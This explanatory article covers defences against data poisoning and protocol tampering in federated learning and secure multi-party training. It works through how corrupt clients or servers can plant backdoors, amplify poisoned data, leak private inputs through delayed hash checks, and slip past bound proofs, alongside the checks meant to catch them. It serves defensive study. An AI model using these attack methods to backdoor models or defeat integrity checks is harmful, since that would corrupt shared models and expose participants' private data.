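# Detecting malicious inputs and halting in privacy-preserving training: defences against data poisoning and their limits

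## How private training works and where an attacker can interfere

Privacy-preserving training methods let several parties train one machine learning model on their combined data without showing that data to each other. The parties may be organisations that cannot pool their records because of regulation or competition. *Helen* (Zheng, Popa et al., 2019) describes two large North American banks that wanted to detect money laundering across institutions, and a healthcare provider that wanted to predict flu outbreaks from the records of seven medical organisations. The parties may also be people's devices, as in the large deployments for predictive typing mentioned in *ACORN* (Bell, Gascón et al., 2023).

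In private training, engineers cannot inspect a data source they distrust, as they could in ordinary training. This makes it harder to catch a participant who contributes corrupted data or falsifies its part of the calculation. Researchers have developed checks that work on hidden data and rules for what happens when a check fails. How much a check can catch depends on what the attacker controls, which differs between the two main ways of organising private training.

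### Federated learning with secure aggregation

In federated learning, a server coordinates training in rounds. It sends the current model to a group of clients, which are parties that contribute data or something computed from data. Each client trains the model further on its own examples and returns an update, a vector of the changes to the model's parameters. The server averages the updates into a new model and starts the next round. According to Bell and colleagues, these vectors easily reach hundreds of thousands or millions of entries, and each aggregation needs at least 100 to 10,000 clients, depending on the application, for acceptable accuracy and privacy.

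The raw data stays with the client, but an update can still reveal a good deal about that data. Secure aggregation reduces this leak by letting the server see only the sum of the updates. Each client usually hides its update by adding random numbers that cancel out when the server adds all the updates together.

Suppose clients A, B and C hold the numbers 4, 7 and 2, each standing in for a whole vector. All arithmetic wraps around at 100, so 104 becomes 4 and −7 becomes 93. Each pair of clients agrees on a secret random number, called a mask: 31 for A and B, 45 for A and C, 17 for B and C. Within each pair, one client adds the mask and the other subtracts it.

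- A sends 4 + 31 + 45 = 80.
- B sends 7 − 31 + 17 = −7, which wraps to 93.
- C sends 2 − 45 − 17 = −60, which wraps to 40.

The server adds 80, 93 and 40 to get 213, then wraps it to 13, the sum of 4, 7 and 2. Any single message is indistinguishable from a random number to the server.

When a client stops responding, known as a dropout, its masks no longer cancel. If C drops out, the server holds 80 + 93, which wraps to 73, although A and B together contributed only 11. The surplus of 62 is the sum of the two masks that C should have cancelled (45 and 17). Clients therefore give each other backup pieces of the short random seeds that generate their masks, and the remaining clients release the pieces the server needs to remove the surplus. In the protocol that Bell and colleagues build on, each client also adds a mask of its own, which the server can remove only for clients that stayed to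 the end. Without this extra mask, a server that had rebuilt C's pairwise masks could read C's number if C's message arrived late.

### Training on secret shares

The other approach uses multi-party computation (MPC), in which several parties jointly compute a function of their private inputs and learn only the result. *Secure and Privacy-Preserving Vertical Federated Learning* (2026) lists two core guarantees, correctness of the output and privacy of everything else. For machine learning, the clients (often called data owners) typically send their data as secret shares to a few servers run by organisations they trust not to collude. *A Pragmatic Introduction to Secure Multi-Party Computation* (Evans, Kolesnikov and Rosulek, 2018) defines a (t, n) secret-sharing scheme as one that splits a secret into n shares such that any t of them reconstruct it and any t − 1 reveal nothing about it.

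Here is the same sum with three servers, all of which must cooperate to reconstruct a value. Each client picks two shares at random and chooses the third so that the row adds up to the client's number, again wrapping at 100.

| | Server 1 | Server 2 | Server 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares of A's 4 | 20 | 35 | 49 |
| Shares of B's 7 | 61 | 12 | 34 |
| Shares of C's 2 | 5 | 88 | 9 |
| Column total, wrapped | 86 | 35 | 92 |

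Each server adds up its column and announces the total. Together the totals come to 213, which wraps to 13. Two servers that pool their columns learn nothing about A's number beyond what the final sum reveals, because the share they lack could be any value.

Servers can add shared values without communicating, but they must exchange messages to multiply them. Because training consists mostly of additions and multiplications, with some harder non-linear steps, the servers can run all of it on shares. They end up holding shares of the finished model, and nobody sees an intermediate one. Clients only submit their data at the start.

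General-purpose MPC that protects against cheating is slow. Zheng and colleagues estimated that such a system would need about three months to train a linear regression model for four parties with 100,000 records each and 90 features. Helen, which they designed for linear models only, needed under three hours. Helen also uses no outside servers, because the participating organisations, usually fewer than ten, do the computing themselves.

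### Three ways to interfere

Writers use "malicious input" loosely, for attacks that need different defences. Data poisoning means corrupting the training data so that the model misbehaves. Model poisoning means submitting a crafted update instead of one computed honestly from data. Protocol tampering means falsifying messages or intermediate values during the joint computation.

A client in federated learning can do all of these. It can mislabel its own examples and then train exactly as instructed. It can also skip the training and send any vector it chooses, which gives it more freedom because the update need not be one that any dataset could produce. Or it can misuse its masks. If B adds 60 instead of the mask of 17 it shares with C, it sends 36, and the server's total is 56 instead of 13.

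B could have produced the same total of 56 by masking correctly and submitting 50 instead of 7, so tampering with the mask gives B no extra power if the server only adds up the updates. Tampering becomes useful once the server demands a proof that B's update is small, because B could give an honest proof about the 7 and add the other 43 through the mask. Bell and colleagues therefore require clients to prove both that their masks are correct and that their updates are within bounds.

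The federated server can also tamper with training by announcing a false sum or sending different clients different models. Bell and colleagues cite an attack by Pasquini and others in which a server extracts a client's input by sending it a specially crafted model. Clients can guard against this by comparing fingerprints of the models they received. *Distributed HDMM* (2025), which applies secure aggregation to statistical queries, does not guarantee a correct output when the server is corrupt, although honest clients' inputs stay confidential.

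In MPC training, clients and servers can mount different attacks. A client that secret-shares its data can poison that data but do little else. It never computes an update, so it cannot poison the model directly unless the design has clients train models locally and share those. The servers can tamper with the computation. If Server 2 in the table announces 45 instead of 35, the result becomes 23, and nobody can detect the change from the totals alone because every total is equally plausible. Hardened protocols attach authentication tags to the shares to expose such changes.

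Tampering of this kind can plant a hidden behaviour in a model as well as garble it. *SafeNet* (Chaudhari, Jagielski and Oprea, 2022) cites earlier work by Escudero and colleagues showing that cheating parties can do this to a classifier trained with an unhardened protocol. In a system such as Helen, where the data owners also do the computing, a single organisation can attempt both poisoning and tampering.

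### What the attacker wants

Some attackers want the model to fail on all kinds of input. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US standards institute NIST (2025) calls this "availability poisoning"; other authors call it "untargeted" or "indiscriminate" poisoning. Because the damage is broad, it usually shows up in ordinary measures such as accuracy. In federated learning, these attacks tend to require control of a large percentage of the clients.

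A targeted attack changes the model's answer on a small number of inputs the attacker chose in advance. A backdoor makes the model misclassify any input that carries a trigger, such as a small patch in the corner of an image, without changing its behaviour on other inputs. Bell and colleagues treat the two as one category. NIST separates them, which seems better because the inputs affected by a targeted attack are fixed during training, while anyone who knows a backdoor's trigger can add it to new inputs afterwards. Either attack can leave overall accuracy almost unchanged, so a model can pass the usual test on held-out data and still be compromised.

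NIST considers poisoning difficult to carry out in practice, because the attacker needs some control over the training process, and it lists only a few documented cases. Users corrupted Microsoft's Tay chatbot within a day of its release in 2016. At about the same time, attackers sent millions of emails to mislead Gmail's spam filter. Someone also fed the malware-scanning service VirusTotal near-copies of a ransomware family until it misclassified that family. All of these systems kept learning from public input. None of the cases involved private training, where the evidence for poisoning is largely experimental.

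### Semi-honest and malicious parties

Cryptographers sort protocols by the misbehaviour they withstand. A semi-honest party follows the protocol but tries to learn as much as it can from the messages it sees, perhaps by pooling them with other parties. A malicious party may deviate from the protocol in any way. The two toy sums above keep the inputs private from semi-honest parties, but neither gives a correct result once someone cheats, as the altered mask and the altered column total showed.

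Evans and colleagues give two reasons to use semi-honest security despite its apparent weakness. It suits cases where participants behave properly now but a thief might later obtain their stored records, and semi-honest protocols often serve as the base for stronger ones. Every guarantee also holds only up to a certain number of corrupt parties. Helen tolerates corruption of all but one party, while the protocols that Chaudhari and colleagues tested use two, three or four servers and tolerate one corrupt server.

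To hold a malicious party to its word, a protocol needs some way to pin down values that nobody else may see. A commitment does this. The sender publishes a value that fixes its secret; the value reveals nothing about the secret (it is hiding), and the sender cannot later open it to a different secret (it is binding). A simple version is to pick a random number r and publish a cryptographic hash of the secret together with r. The checks on updates rely more on the Pedersen commitment, which fixes a whole vector v₁, …, vₙ in a single value:

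$$C = g_0^{\,r}\, g_1^{\,v_1} \cdots g_n^{\,v_n}$$

The g's are public elements of a mathematical group in which finding exponents is believed to be infeasible, and r is again random. Multiplying two commitments adds their exponents, so the product is a commitment to the sum of the two vectors. This lets a server compute a commitment to the sum of all updates without opening any of them. Bell and colleagues' commitments take only 256 bits for a vector of any length.

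A zero-knowledge proof convinces a verifier that the prover knows a secret satisfying some public condition, and reveals nothing else. For example, a prover can show that a Sudoku puzzle has a solution without revealing the solution. A prover can also combine the proof with a commitment to prove statements such as "the vector inside this commitment has no entry larger than 10". Proofs that an update's size stays within a bound take this form. The condition must be one that a computer can evaluate on the hidden values.

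These tools let honest parties detect cheating but cannot force a cheater to finish the protocol. In any two-party protocol, one party learns the result first and can withhold the last message. Most protocols for malicious parties therefore promise only security with abort, meaning that the honest parties receive either the correct result or none, and the cheater may see the result before deciding which. Evans and colleagues add that whether the protocol stops must not depend on an honest party's input, because stopping would then leak information. This condition matters for any system that halts automatically.

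In Helen, one party can prevent the others from getting a model by refusing to take part. Zheng and colleagues leave that problem to the law because they consider such refusals easy to detect. Stronger guarantees include identifiable abort, where the honest parties learn who cheated, and guaranteed output delivery, where they get a result even if someone cheats.

### A correct computation on dishonest inputs

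The formal definition of security against malicious parties does not rule out false inputs, however carefully the cryptography is done. Evans and colleagues explain the definition using an imaginary trusted referee. Every party privately sends its input to the referee, who computes the agreed function and returns the result. A real protocol counts as secure if an attacker can achieve nothing in it that the attacker could not also have achieved against the referee. Since a party can send the referee any input, lying about one's data does not count as an attack on the protocol under this definition.

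A maliciously secure protocol guarantees that the parties compute the agreed function correctly on the inputs supplied, but not that those inputs are honest. If B's true number is 7 but it shares 50, every server still adds correctly, every authentication tag verifies, and the answer is 56.

Zheng and colleagues place poisoning outside Helen's scope because "there is no way to ensure that a party provides true data". Helen's training algorithm uses a client's feature table X and labels y only through two summaries, (XᵀX + ρI)⁻¹ and Xᵀy, where ρ is a public constant. Each client publishes both in encrypted form, which commits it to them, and proves in zero knowledge that they have the right mathematical structure and are consistent with each other. In every later step, it proves that it used the same summaries. This prevents attacks in which a client switches datasets during training or passes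 off another party's encrypted input as its own. But the proofs establish only that the summaries belong to some dataset, so invented data passes if its values lie in the permitted range.

Chaudhari and colleagues ran known poisoning attacks against logistic regression and neural network models trained under existing MPC frameworks, with 20 clients contributing data. The protocols worked correctly, but they trained the models on whatever data they received. An attacker who controlled a single client's dataset reached a success rate of 100% with a backdoor attack and more than 83% with a targeted attack, and standard accuracy metrics did not reveal either one.

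Protocol designers generally know about the gap but leave it for others to address. *Secure Sparse Matrix Multiplications and their Applications to Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning* (2025) assumes well-formed inputs and excludes forged data meant to make the protocol leak private information, which it describes as in line with related work. Rose, Lycklama and colleagues (2024) write in *UTrace* that privacy makes the problem worse, because the usual remedy of inspecting and cleaning the training data is not directly available.

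Instead of plain training, the parties can choose to compute a function that checks the inputs before training, and malicious security then guarantees that the check runs as agreed. Chaudhari and colleagues take a step in this direction by extending the definition of security, so that a training protocol counts as secure only if it computes its function securely and the resulting model also withstands a stated number of poisoned clients. Most defences against poisoned inputs follow the same idea, and they are only as good as the rule the parties write. Suppose the three clients agree to add their numbers but leave out any above 10. B's 50 is then excluded, and the answer is 6. If B submits 10 instead, the rule accepts it, and the answer is 16, whereas honest inputs would have given 13.

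## Detecting parties that tamper with the computation

A rule about inputs helps only if the servers apply it as agreed. In the earlier secret-sharing example, one server falsified the result by announcing a wrong total, and the others could not tell. A corrupt server could use the same trick to disable a rule against large inputs or alter the model during training.

Protocols detect tampering by servers in two main ways. One is to attach a tag to every shared value. A server that changes the value cannot adjust the tag to match without knowing a secret key. The other is to have two servers compute the same message so that the receiver can compare the copies. Tags work even if every server but one is corrupt. Comparing copies adds much less overhead but requires most of the servers to be honest.

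### Tags that depend on a secret key

The best-known tag check is the one in SPDZ, a family of protocols that Damgård, Pastro and colleagues introduced in *Multiparty Computation from Somewhat Homomorphic Encryption*. The servers hold shares of a random key a, which none of them knows. For every value x in the computation, they hold shares of x and of its tag, a·x. Earlier designs gave each share a separate tag for each server, so the work grew with the square of the number of servers. SPDZ tags the value itself under one common key, so the work grows in proportion to that number.

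For example, three servers might calculate modulo 101, so numbers wrap around at 101. If the key is 17 and the value is 5, the tag is 17 × 5 = 85.

| | Server 1 | Server 2 | Server 3 | Sum, wrapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the value x | 40 | 22 | 44 | 5 |
| Share of the key a | 30 | 60 | 28 | 17 |
| Share of the tag a·x | 12 | 90 | 84 | 85 |
| Test number if the servers open 5 | 64 | 93 | 45 | 0 |
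| Test number if the servers open 8 | 75 | 14 | 62 | 50 |

To open x, the servers announce their shares of it and add them up. To check the opened value, each server multiplies it by its share of the key and subtracts the product from its share of the tag. Server 1, for example, calculates 12 − 30 × 5 = −138, which wraps to 64. The three servers' results add up to the tag minus the key times the opened value, which is 0 if the servers opened the true value.

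If Server 2 announces 25 instead of 22, everyone reconstructs 8. The test numbers then add up to 85 − 17 × 8 = −51, which wraps to 50. The servers stop because the sum is not 0.

The servers must commit to their test numbers before revealing them. Otherwise Server 2 could wait until it had seen 75 and 62 from the others, then announce 65 to bring the sum to 0. The notes of an *MPC Study Group* describe this form of the test, in which the servers commit to their numbers, reveal them and add them up without disclosing the key.

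A shift of e in the opened value changes the result of the test by −a·e, where a is the key. To hide its shift of 3, Server 2 would have to add 3 × 17 = 51 to its own test number, but it does not know that the key is 17. Each of the 101 possible keys requires a different correction, so a guess succeeds with probability 1/101, which is far too high for real use. With a prime modulus close to 2⁶⁴, the probability falls to about 1 in 18 billion billion.

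This calculation depends on the modulus being prime. Modulo 100, a shift of 50 would pass whenever the key was even, because 50 times an even number is a multiple of 100. Ordinary processors calculate modulo a power of two, which has the same weakness. In *Fantastic Four* (2021), Dalskov, Escudero and Keller address it in their three-server protocol by storing each value with extra bits and drawing the key from that extra range. Each extra bit halves the attacker's chance of passing the check. Brüggemann and Schneider (2026), in *When Trying to Catch Cheaters Breaks the MPC*, give 40 bits as the usual security level for such checks, which leaves the attacker a chance of about one in a trillion.

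### From single values to a whole training run

The servers can update the tags for an addition without any extra messages. When they add their shares of x and y, they also add their shares of the two tags, which gives shares of a·(x + y), the correct tag for the sum.

Multiplication takes more work. Before the computation starts, the servers prepare random secret numbers u and v together with their product w, all of them shared and tagged. To multiply x by y, they open only the differences x − u and y − v, which reveal nothing because u and v are random. They then use the identity

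$$xy = w + (x-u)\,v + (y-v)\,u + (x-u)(y-v)$$

Each term on the right is a shared number, a shared number times a public one, or entirely public, so the servers can finish without exchanging more messages. If the prepared numbers are correct, a corrupt server can affect the result only by giving a false value when the servers open a number, and the tags cover every opening. A corrupt server could also spoil the preparation so that w is not the product of u and v. The servers therefore use up a second set of prepared numbers to test the first.

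Preparation takes most of the time. In tests by Damgård and colleagues with three parties on a local network, preparing one 64-bit multiplication took about 13 milliseconds, while carrying it out took 0.05 milliseconds. The servers can do the preparation in advance because it requires neither the data nor the function.

Inputs receive their tags in a similar way. The servers reveal a prepared random number r only to the data's owner. The owner announces x − r, where x is the input, and the servers add this public difference to their shares of r. The procedure gives a valid tag to any number the owner chooses, including one from a poisoned dataset.

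Training opens an enormous number of values, and a separate test for each would be slow. The servers instead keep a record of what they opened and test a random combination of it at the end. Once they can no longer change any of the openings, they generate a public random number e. They weight the first opened value by e, the second by e², and so on. For opened values x₁ to x_T with tags t₁ to t_T, they check that

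$$\sum_{j=1}^{T} e^{\,j}\,(t_j - a\,x_j) = 0$$

The random weights stop errors from cancelling. Suppose the servers also hold the value 9, whose tag is 17 × 9 = 153, which wraps to 52. A corrupt server changes the 5 to 8 and the 9 to 6. If the servers simply added the two test results, they would get 0 and miss the tampering. With e = 2, the weights are 2 and 4, the weighted sum is 1, and the servers stop. The attacker would go undetected only if e were 0 or 1.

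T altered values can escape detection for at most T choices of e, because a polynomial of degree T has at most T roots. For a billion openings and a prime near 2⁶⁴, the chance of escaping detection is at most about 1 in 18 billion.

In the original protocol, the servers reveal the key during this final test, after committing to their parts of the sum. Anyone who knows the key can forge tags, so the servers cannot continue computing on the same shares. Dalskov and colleagues keep the key secret in their three-server protocol, which requires one extra multiplication per check. The servers can then check at intervals during a long computation and delete old records as they go.

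If the test fails in SPDZ, the servers stop before they reveal the output, but they do not learn who cheated.

### Comparing duplicate messages

With four servers, at most one of them corrupt, a protocol can detect tampering without tags. The four-server protocol of Dalskov and colleagues splits each value into four parts that add up to it, and each server receives every part except one. Modulo 101, the value 5 might become 30, 50, 11 and 15. Server 1 lacks the 30, Server 2 lacks the 50, and so on. No server can work out the value alone, but any two can do so together.

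Multiplying two values means multiplying each part of one by each part of the other. At least two servers hold the parts needed to calculate each of these products. When a third server needs the result, one of the two sends it in masked form and the other sends a hash, a short fingerprint of the same message. The receiver hashes the message and compares the result with the hash it was sent. Since at most one server is corrupt, at least one sender is honest, so a false message will not match the hash from the other server.

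This check needs no key and very little preparation. The four servers send six numbers in total for each multiplication. The hashes add almost no communication, because a single hash can cover all the messages that one server would otherwise have to duplicate.

The protection fails if two servers collude. They could send a false message with a matching hash, or pool their parts to read every secret. SPDZ would still detect tampering by two or even three of the four servers.

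With three servers, each part is held by only two of them, and some products can be calculated by only one server, so no other server can supply a second copy. Dalskov and colleagues use tags in that case. SWIFT, a 2021 protocol for three servers, still compares copies but has two servers do most of the computation. The third joins at the end, receives enough masked data to recompute the messages the other two exchanged, and sends each of them a hash to compare.

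### Why a late check can leak data

Checking hashes after every multiplication would slow the servers down, so several protocols run the whole computation first and compare hashes just before they reveal the output. This check still detects the cheating, but Brüggemann and Schneider found that it can come too late to protect the data.

Suppose the servers multiply two secrets to obtain c, and then multiply c by a third secret, d. During the first multiplication, a corrupt server sends a false message to an honest one, which gets c + 1 instead of c. Without an immediate check, the honest server uses c + 1 in the second multiplication, and its result is wrong by an amount that depends on its share of d. Another honest server still has the correct c and gets the correct result.

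The corrupt server should receive this result from one honest server and its hash from the other. The result and the hashed value now differ by a share of d that the corrupt server was never meant to see. It can find that share by trying possible values until one matches the hash, then work out d from the shares it already holds. The final check correctly fails, but by then the corrupt server has learned someone else's private value. Trying every possibility is practical for 32-bit numbers, and Brüggemann and Schneider consider even 64-bit numbers too small to prevent the attack.

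The four-server protocols Trident (2020), Fantastic Four (2021) and Quad (2025) all have this flaw. SWIFT seems to avoid it during multiplication, but its description is ambiguous about when the servers check inputs, and one reading allows a similar attack. The published security proofs did not reveal the problem because they covered a simpler version of each protocol that checks every message immediately. The faster version, which delays the checks, appeared only in the accompanying text, and later designs copied it.

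Brüggemann and Schneider also confirmed their attack on MP-SPDZ, which they describe as the most popular MPC framework, and found vulnerable code in two other packages. They notified the maintainers on 30 January 2026. By the time the paper was published in March, the maintainers had either fixed the affected protocols or added warnings to them.

One fix is to check each layer of multiplications before any server uses its results in another multiplication. MP-SPDZ now does this. The number of checks then grows with the length of the longest chain of multiplications, which is long in training because each step builds on the model from the previous step.

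Brüggemann and Schneider propose a more efficient repair that keeps the single check at the end. The servers feed all the hashes into a small secure computation, which reveals only whether they all matched. Revealing each comparison separately could leak information about d, because whether a particular pair of hashes matches may depend on it. A cheater who receives only the combined result always gets "no match", which they could have predicted. The computation multiplies each difference between two hashes by a secret random number and adds up the products. The sum is 0 if all the hashes match and a random number if they do not, apart from a negligible chance of error. For Trident, this takes three extra multiplications, however long the main computation was.

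SPDZ also postpones its check, but it does so by design, and its proof covers the delay. A fresh random number hides every value the servers open along the way, so a server working with a falsified value still sends numbers that look random. The servers also send no second copy that a cheater could compare with the first.

### Attacks on training without these checks

Much research on private training and several software frameworks assume semi-honest servers and omit the checks. A common justification is that the servers belong to established organisations, which would not risk their reputation by cheating. This argument holds only if others would notice the cheating, for instance because the finished model would perform badly on test data.

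Jagielski, Rachuri and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *Covert Attacks on Machine Learning Training in Passively Secure MPC*. (Passive security is another term for semi-honest security.) Their attacker controls a server, and its only ability is to add an error of its choice to the product whenever the servers multiply two shared values. Nearly all semi-honest protocols allow this. The attacker must choose its errors without seeing the training data or the model.

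This limits the attacker less than it seems to. Training calculates a gradient for each example, which is the direction in which that example should move the model's parameters. The calculation uses multiplications, and the attacker can tamper with them to add a fixed amount to a gradient. By tampering with other steps, it can also make an example count far more than it should or, in some models, not at all. The attacker prepares the errors in advance using its own data.

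Jagielski and colleagues ran the attacks in a simulator they wrote, not on a real MPC system. The simulator trains on unencrypted data, uses the same approximations as MPC protocols and inserts the errors where a corrupt server could. They trained logistic regression models, which are linear, and two-layer neural networks. The poisoning experiments used Fashion MNIST, a set of small clothing images, and two standard datasets, Texas and Purchase. For Texas and Purchase, the honest parties had 20,000 training records and the attacker had another 20,000 from the same source.

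In the backdoor experiments, the attacker wanted the model to classify any input from class 0 as class 1 if its first feature was 1. In the targeted experiments, the attacker wanted the model to misclassify five particular test examples. Both attacks succeeded almost every time against logistic regression, and average accuracy never fell by more than 2.3%.

Neural networks were harder to attack because two networks that behave alike can have completely different parameters, so errors prepared for one do not carry over to another. Jagielski and colleagues avoided this problem by concentrating the backdoor in a single neuron. The backdoor again succeeded at very high rates and reduced accuracy by no more than 4%.

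A corrupt server can also help a client that poisons its data. In one set of experiments, the client contributed between 2 and 10 mislabelled examples for each target, too few to have much effect on logistic regression by themselves. When the server amplified those examples, the attack's success rate on the Texas data rose from 8% to 100%, while accuracy stayed at 60%. A defence that relies on poisoned records being few may fail if a server helps the poisoner.

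The attacker also weakened privacy by exaggerating the influence of chosen examples, which made it easier to tell from the finished model whether a given record was in the training data. For logistic regression on the Texas data, with one false alarm per thousand records outside the training data, the attacker could identify 76% of the records in it instead of 3%.

### What test accuracy can expose

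Some of the attacks visibly damaged the model. The most severe let the attacker reconstruct a training image from the finished model, with an average error of 1.7% of the pixel range for logistic regression and 3.6% for neural networks. But this attack overwrote the model, reducing its accuracy to 10%, no better than guessing among ten classes.

Jagielski and colleagues also class their attack on fairness as detectable. Five parties each contributed census data from a different US state, and the attacker tried to make the model perform worse for California. In one version, a neural network's accuracy fell by 7.2 percentage points for California and by 2.7 for the other states.

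Whether an attack stays hidden can also depend on the model. Amplifying poisoned data barely lowered the accuracy of logistic regression, but it lowered a neural network's accuracy on the Purchase data from 54% to 41%. The attack that reveals who was in the training data is listed as stealthy in the paper's overview, but it lowered the neural network's accuracy on Purchase by 8% on average.

Test accuracy is a poor substitute for checking the computation. It can expose sabotage, but a drop of 2% or 4% looks like an ordinary result unless the parties know how accurate the model would have been after an honest run. They usually do not, because they have only the run that the attacker took part in. Chaudhari and colleagues found the same weakness when clients poisoned the data.

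Low accuracy can also be detected too late. In the reconstruction attack, the attacker has the image as soon as it receives the model, so a failed accuracy test afterwards cannot prevent the leak. The servers could measure accuracy on shares and release the model only if the result was good enough, but in a protocol without other checks, the corrupt server could falsify that measurement too. Jagielski and colleagues note that adding a single error is enough to reverse the outcome of a secure comparison.

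Their claim that the attacks carry essentially no risk of detection is stronger than the experiments can support. They judged stealth by accuracy alone and did not try methods that search a finished model for backdoors. Their models were small, as is usual in this field because training under MPC is so resource-intensive. The attacker also had plenty of data resembling the honest parties' data, which a real attacker might lack. The results still undermine the argument from reputation, because that argument fails if cheating is hard to notice, even if it is not impossible to detect.

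### What the checks cost

Protocols secure against malicious servers would stop all of these attacks. Their overhead depends mainly on how many servers might be corrupt.

Detecting tampering requires much more computation and communication if all servers but one may be corrupt, which includes every two-party protocol. *Efficient and High-Accuracy Private CNN Inference with Helper-Assisted Malicious Security* (2025) puts the gap between such protocols and those with weaker guarantees at about a factor of ten. *Privacy-Preserving Robustness Verification for Neural Networks* (2026) measures the difference directly, although for analysing a finished network rather than training one. On the same task in MP-SPDZ, switching from a semi-honest protocol to a SPDZ-style one increased the time from 183 to 586 seconds, a factor of 3.2, and the data exchanged from 1.26 to 10.88 terabytes, a factor of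 8.7. These times exclude the preparation phase, which also becomes more demanding.

A semi-honest protocol designed for the same task took only 4.3 seconds. Much of the running time in the comparison therefore comes from using general-purpose software. A specialised protocol with checks might take far less than 586 seconds, but nobody has built one for this task yet. Training is more demanding still, and *SecDVA* (2026), a framework for valuing data before a sale, describes complete training runs under malicious two-party computation as impractical in realistic applications.

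With an honest majority, detecting tampering can add almost no overhead. *Malicious security comes free in honest majority MPC* (2022) presents a protocol whose final check grows more slowly than the computation itself, so for large computations each multiplication takes the same amount of work as in the semi-honest version.

The most relevant comparison for training is still that of Dalskov and colleagues (2021), whose benchmarks included training a classifier for handwritten digits. Their four-server protocol with malicious security performed about as well as an efficient three-server protocol with semi-honest security, so the added protection mainly required a fourth server. These timings predate the repair of the delayed check. MP-SPDZ now checks after every round, so the current version may be slower.

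Federated learning can limit the overhead of MPC by using it only to combine updates. *Privacy-Preserving Federated Loss Exploration for Vision-Based Perception under Non-IID Data* (2026) does this for fleets in which each vehicle trains locally. The semi-honest protocols finished in about 30 seconds. The paper describes the overhead of malicious security with an honest majority as moderate and suggests doing the extra preparation while the vehicles are parked.

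Jagielski and colleagues also considered protecting only part of the computation. In one implementation they cite, the softmax function, which turns a model's raw outputs into probabilities, takes less than 1% of the computing time. Securing that step alone would stop an attacker from exaggerating the influence of chosen examples, but not from planting the backdoors described above, which work by adding errors to other multiplications.

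They suggest countering those by checking a random sample of the multiplications, although they do not know how to build such a protocol efficiently. Their attack on Fashion MNIST altered about 1.5 million multiplications, so checking 1 in 50,000 would almost certainly catch it. But they expect an attacker could succeed with far fewer changes. If an attack altered 15,000 multiplications, checking at the same rate would miss it about three times in four. The random combination in SPDZ does not have this weakness, because it covers every opened value and a single false one makes the check fail.

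## Proving that a hidden update stays within a bound

Authentication tags and duplicate messages can make servers apply an agreed rule. In federated learning, that rule is usually a norm bound, an upper limit on the size of each client's update. The bound limits how far one client can push the shared model in a round, but an attacker can still do damage with small updates.

Protocols measure an update's size in two ways. The L2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared entries, and the L-infinity norm is the largest entry, ignoring its sign. For the update (3, −4, 2), the L2 norm is √29, or about 5.4, and the L-infinity norm is 4. In its tests, *Armadillo* (Ma, Karthikeyan, Guo and colleagues, 2025) limited the L-infinity norm to 6 and the L2 norm to 512. A vector of 16,384 entries that all equal 6 would meet the L-infinity limit but not the L2 limit, because its L2 norm is 768.

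A server that can see an update can measure its size. Under secure aggregation, the server receives a masked vector that looks random whatever the size of the update, so the client has to prove that the update is within the bound without revealing it.

### One round of ACORN-detect

Bell and colleagues designed two protocols that include such proofs. ACORN-detect stops when something is wrong, while ACORN-robust can also remove the clients responsible.

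In ACORN-detect, each client hides its update with pairwise masks and a mask of its own, as described earlier, but it shares pairwise masks with only a limited number of other clients. It sends the server the masked update together with two Pedersen commitments, one to the update and one to its total mask, the sum of all the masks it used. It also sends zero-knowledge proofs of three statements:

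- The masked update is the sum of the committed update and the committed mask.
- Every entry of the committed update lies in the permitted range.
- The committed update satisfies the chosen rule, such as a limit on its L2 norm.

The range of each entry matters even if the parties only want to limit the L2 norm. To save bandwidth, clients pack several entries into one large number before masking them, and an oversized entry would overflow into the neighbouring entries.

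These proofs alone would not stop the trick from the earlier example, in which client B proves that its 7 is within bounds and adds another 43 through its mask. B's correct masks, −31 and 17, add up to 86 after wrapping. If B instead commits to a mask of 29 and sends 36, all three statements are still true, because 7 + 29 = 36 and 7 is within the limit of 10.

ACORN-detect checks the sum of the clients' masks rather than each mask separately. Once the server knows which clients have dropped out, it computes the sum of the masks that it has to remove. The masks in the clients' commitments must add up to the same number. Bell and colleagues consider it far too inefficient to have each client prove that it derived its mask correctly from its seeds, because the proof would have to cover every step of the key agreement and of the function that turns seeds into masks.

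Ignoring the masks that clients add on their own, the total in the example should be 0. A has committed to 76, B to 29 and C to 38. These add up to 143, which wraps to 43, so the check fails.

The server cannot open the commitments, but it can multiply them to get a commitment to the sum. Let Cᵢ be client i's mask commitment, rᵢ the random number that hides the mask in it, and s the total that the server is about to remove. The server calculates

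$$C = \frac{\prod_i C_i}{g^{s}}$$

where g stands for the public elements that carry the mask's entries. If the committed masks add up to s, the powers of g cancel and C is simply h raised to the sum of the rᵢ, where h is the public element that carries the random numbers. The clients then prove together that they know this exponent, although none of them knows it alone:

1. Each client picks a random number kᵢ and sends Kᵢ = h^kᵢ.
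2. The server reveals a random challenge e.
3. Each client replies with tᵢ = rᵢ·e + kᵢ.
4. The server adds the replies to get t and checks that

$$h^{t} = C^{\,e} \prod_i K_i$$

In the example, C would still contain g⁴³, and B could not find a reply that satisfies the equation without solving a problem cryptographers believe is infeasible. The replies reveal nothing about the rᵢ because each client has added a fresh random number.

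In many zero-knowledge proofs, the prover calculates the challenge by hashing all the earlier messages, so nobody can choose it. The clients here do not see each other's messages, and sending every message to every client would use too much bandwidth. The server therefore picks the challenge, but it has to commit to its choice before it sees any Kᵢ. A client aborts if the server later reveals a different number.

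The server aborts the round if any client's proof fails, if the joint mask check fails or if too few clients respond. A failed mask check cannot identify the cheater because it tests only the total, and Ma and colleagues found that honest clients who drop out at the wrong moment can also cause a failure. The check comes last, when the server already knows the total mask, so it keeps an honest server from using a corrupted sum but does not prevent the server from calculating one.

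Clients also have reason to abort, for example when a server lists the same client as both a survivor and a dropout. The server could then collect the backup pieces for both kinds of mask and read that client's update.

### Turning a limit into an equation

The proof system in ACORN verifies equations, so a limit, which is an inequality, must first be rewritten as an equation. This can be done by requiring the limit minus the value to equal a sum of squares, which is never negative.

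Suppose each entry x must lie between 0 and 10. An entry is in this range exactly when x(10 − x) is not negative. The client writes 4x(10 − x) + 1 as a sum of three squares. Multiplying by 4 and adding 1 ensures that three squares are always enough, since some numbers would otherwise need four.

- For x = 7, the result is 85, which equals 9² + 2² + 0².
- For x = 50, the result is −7,999, which is not a sum of squares.

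The client commits to the numbers 9, 2 and 0 along with the entry itself, then proves that the equation holds.

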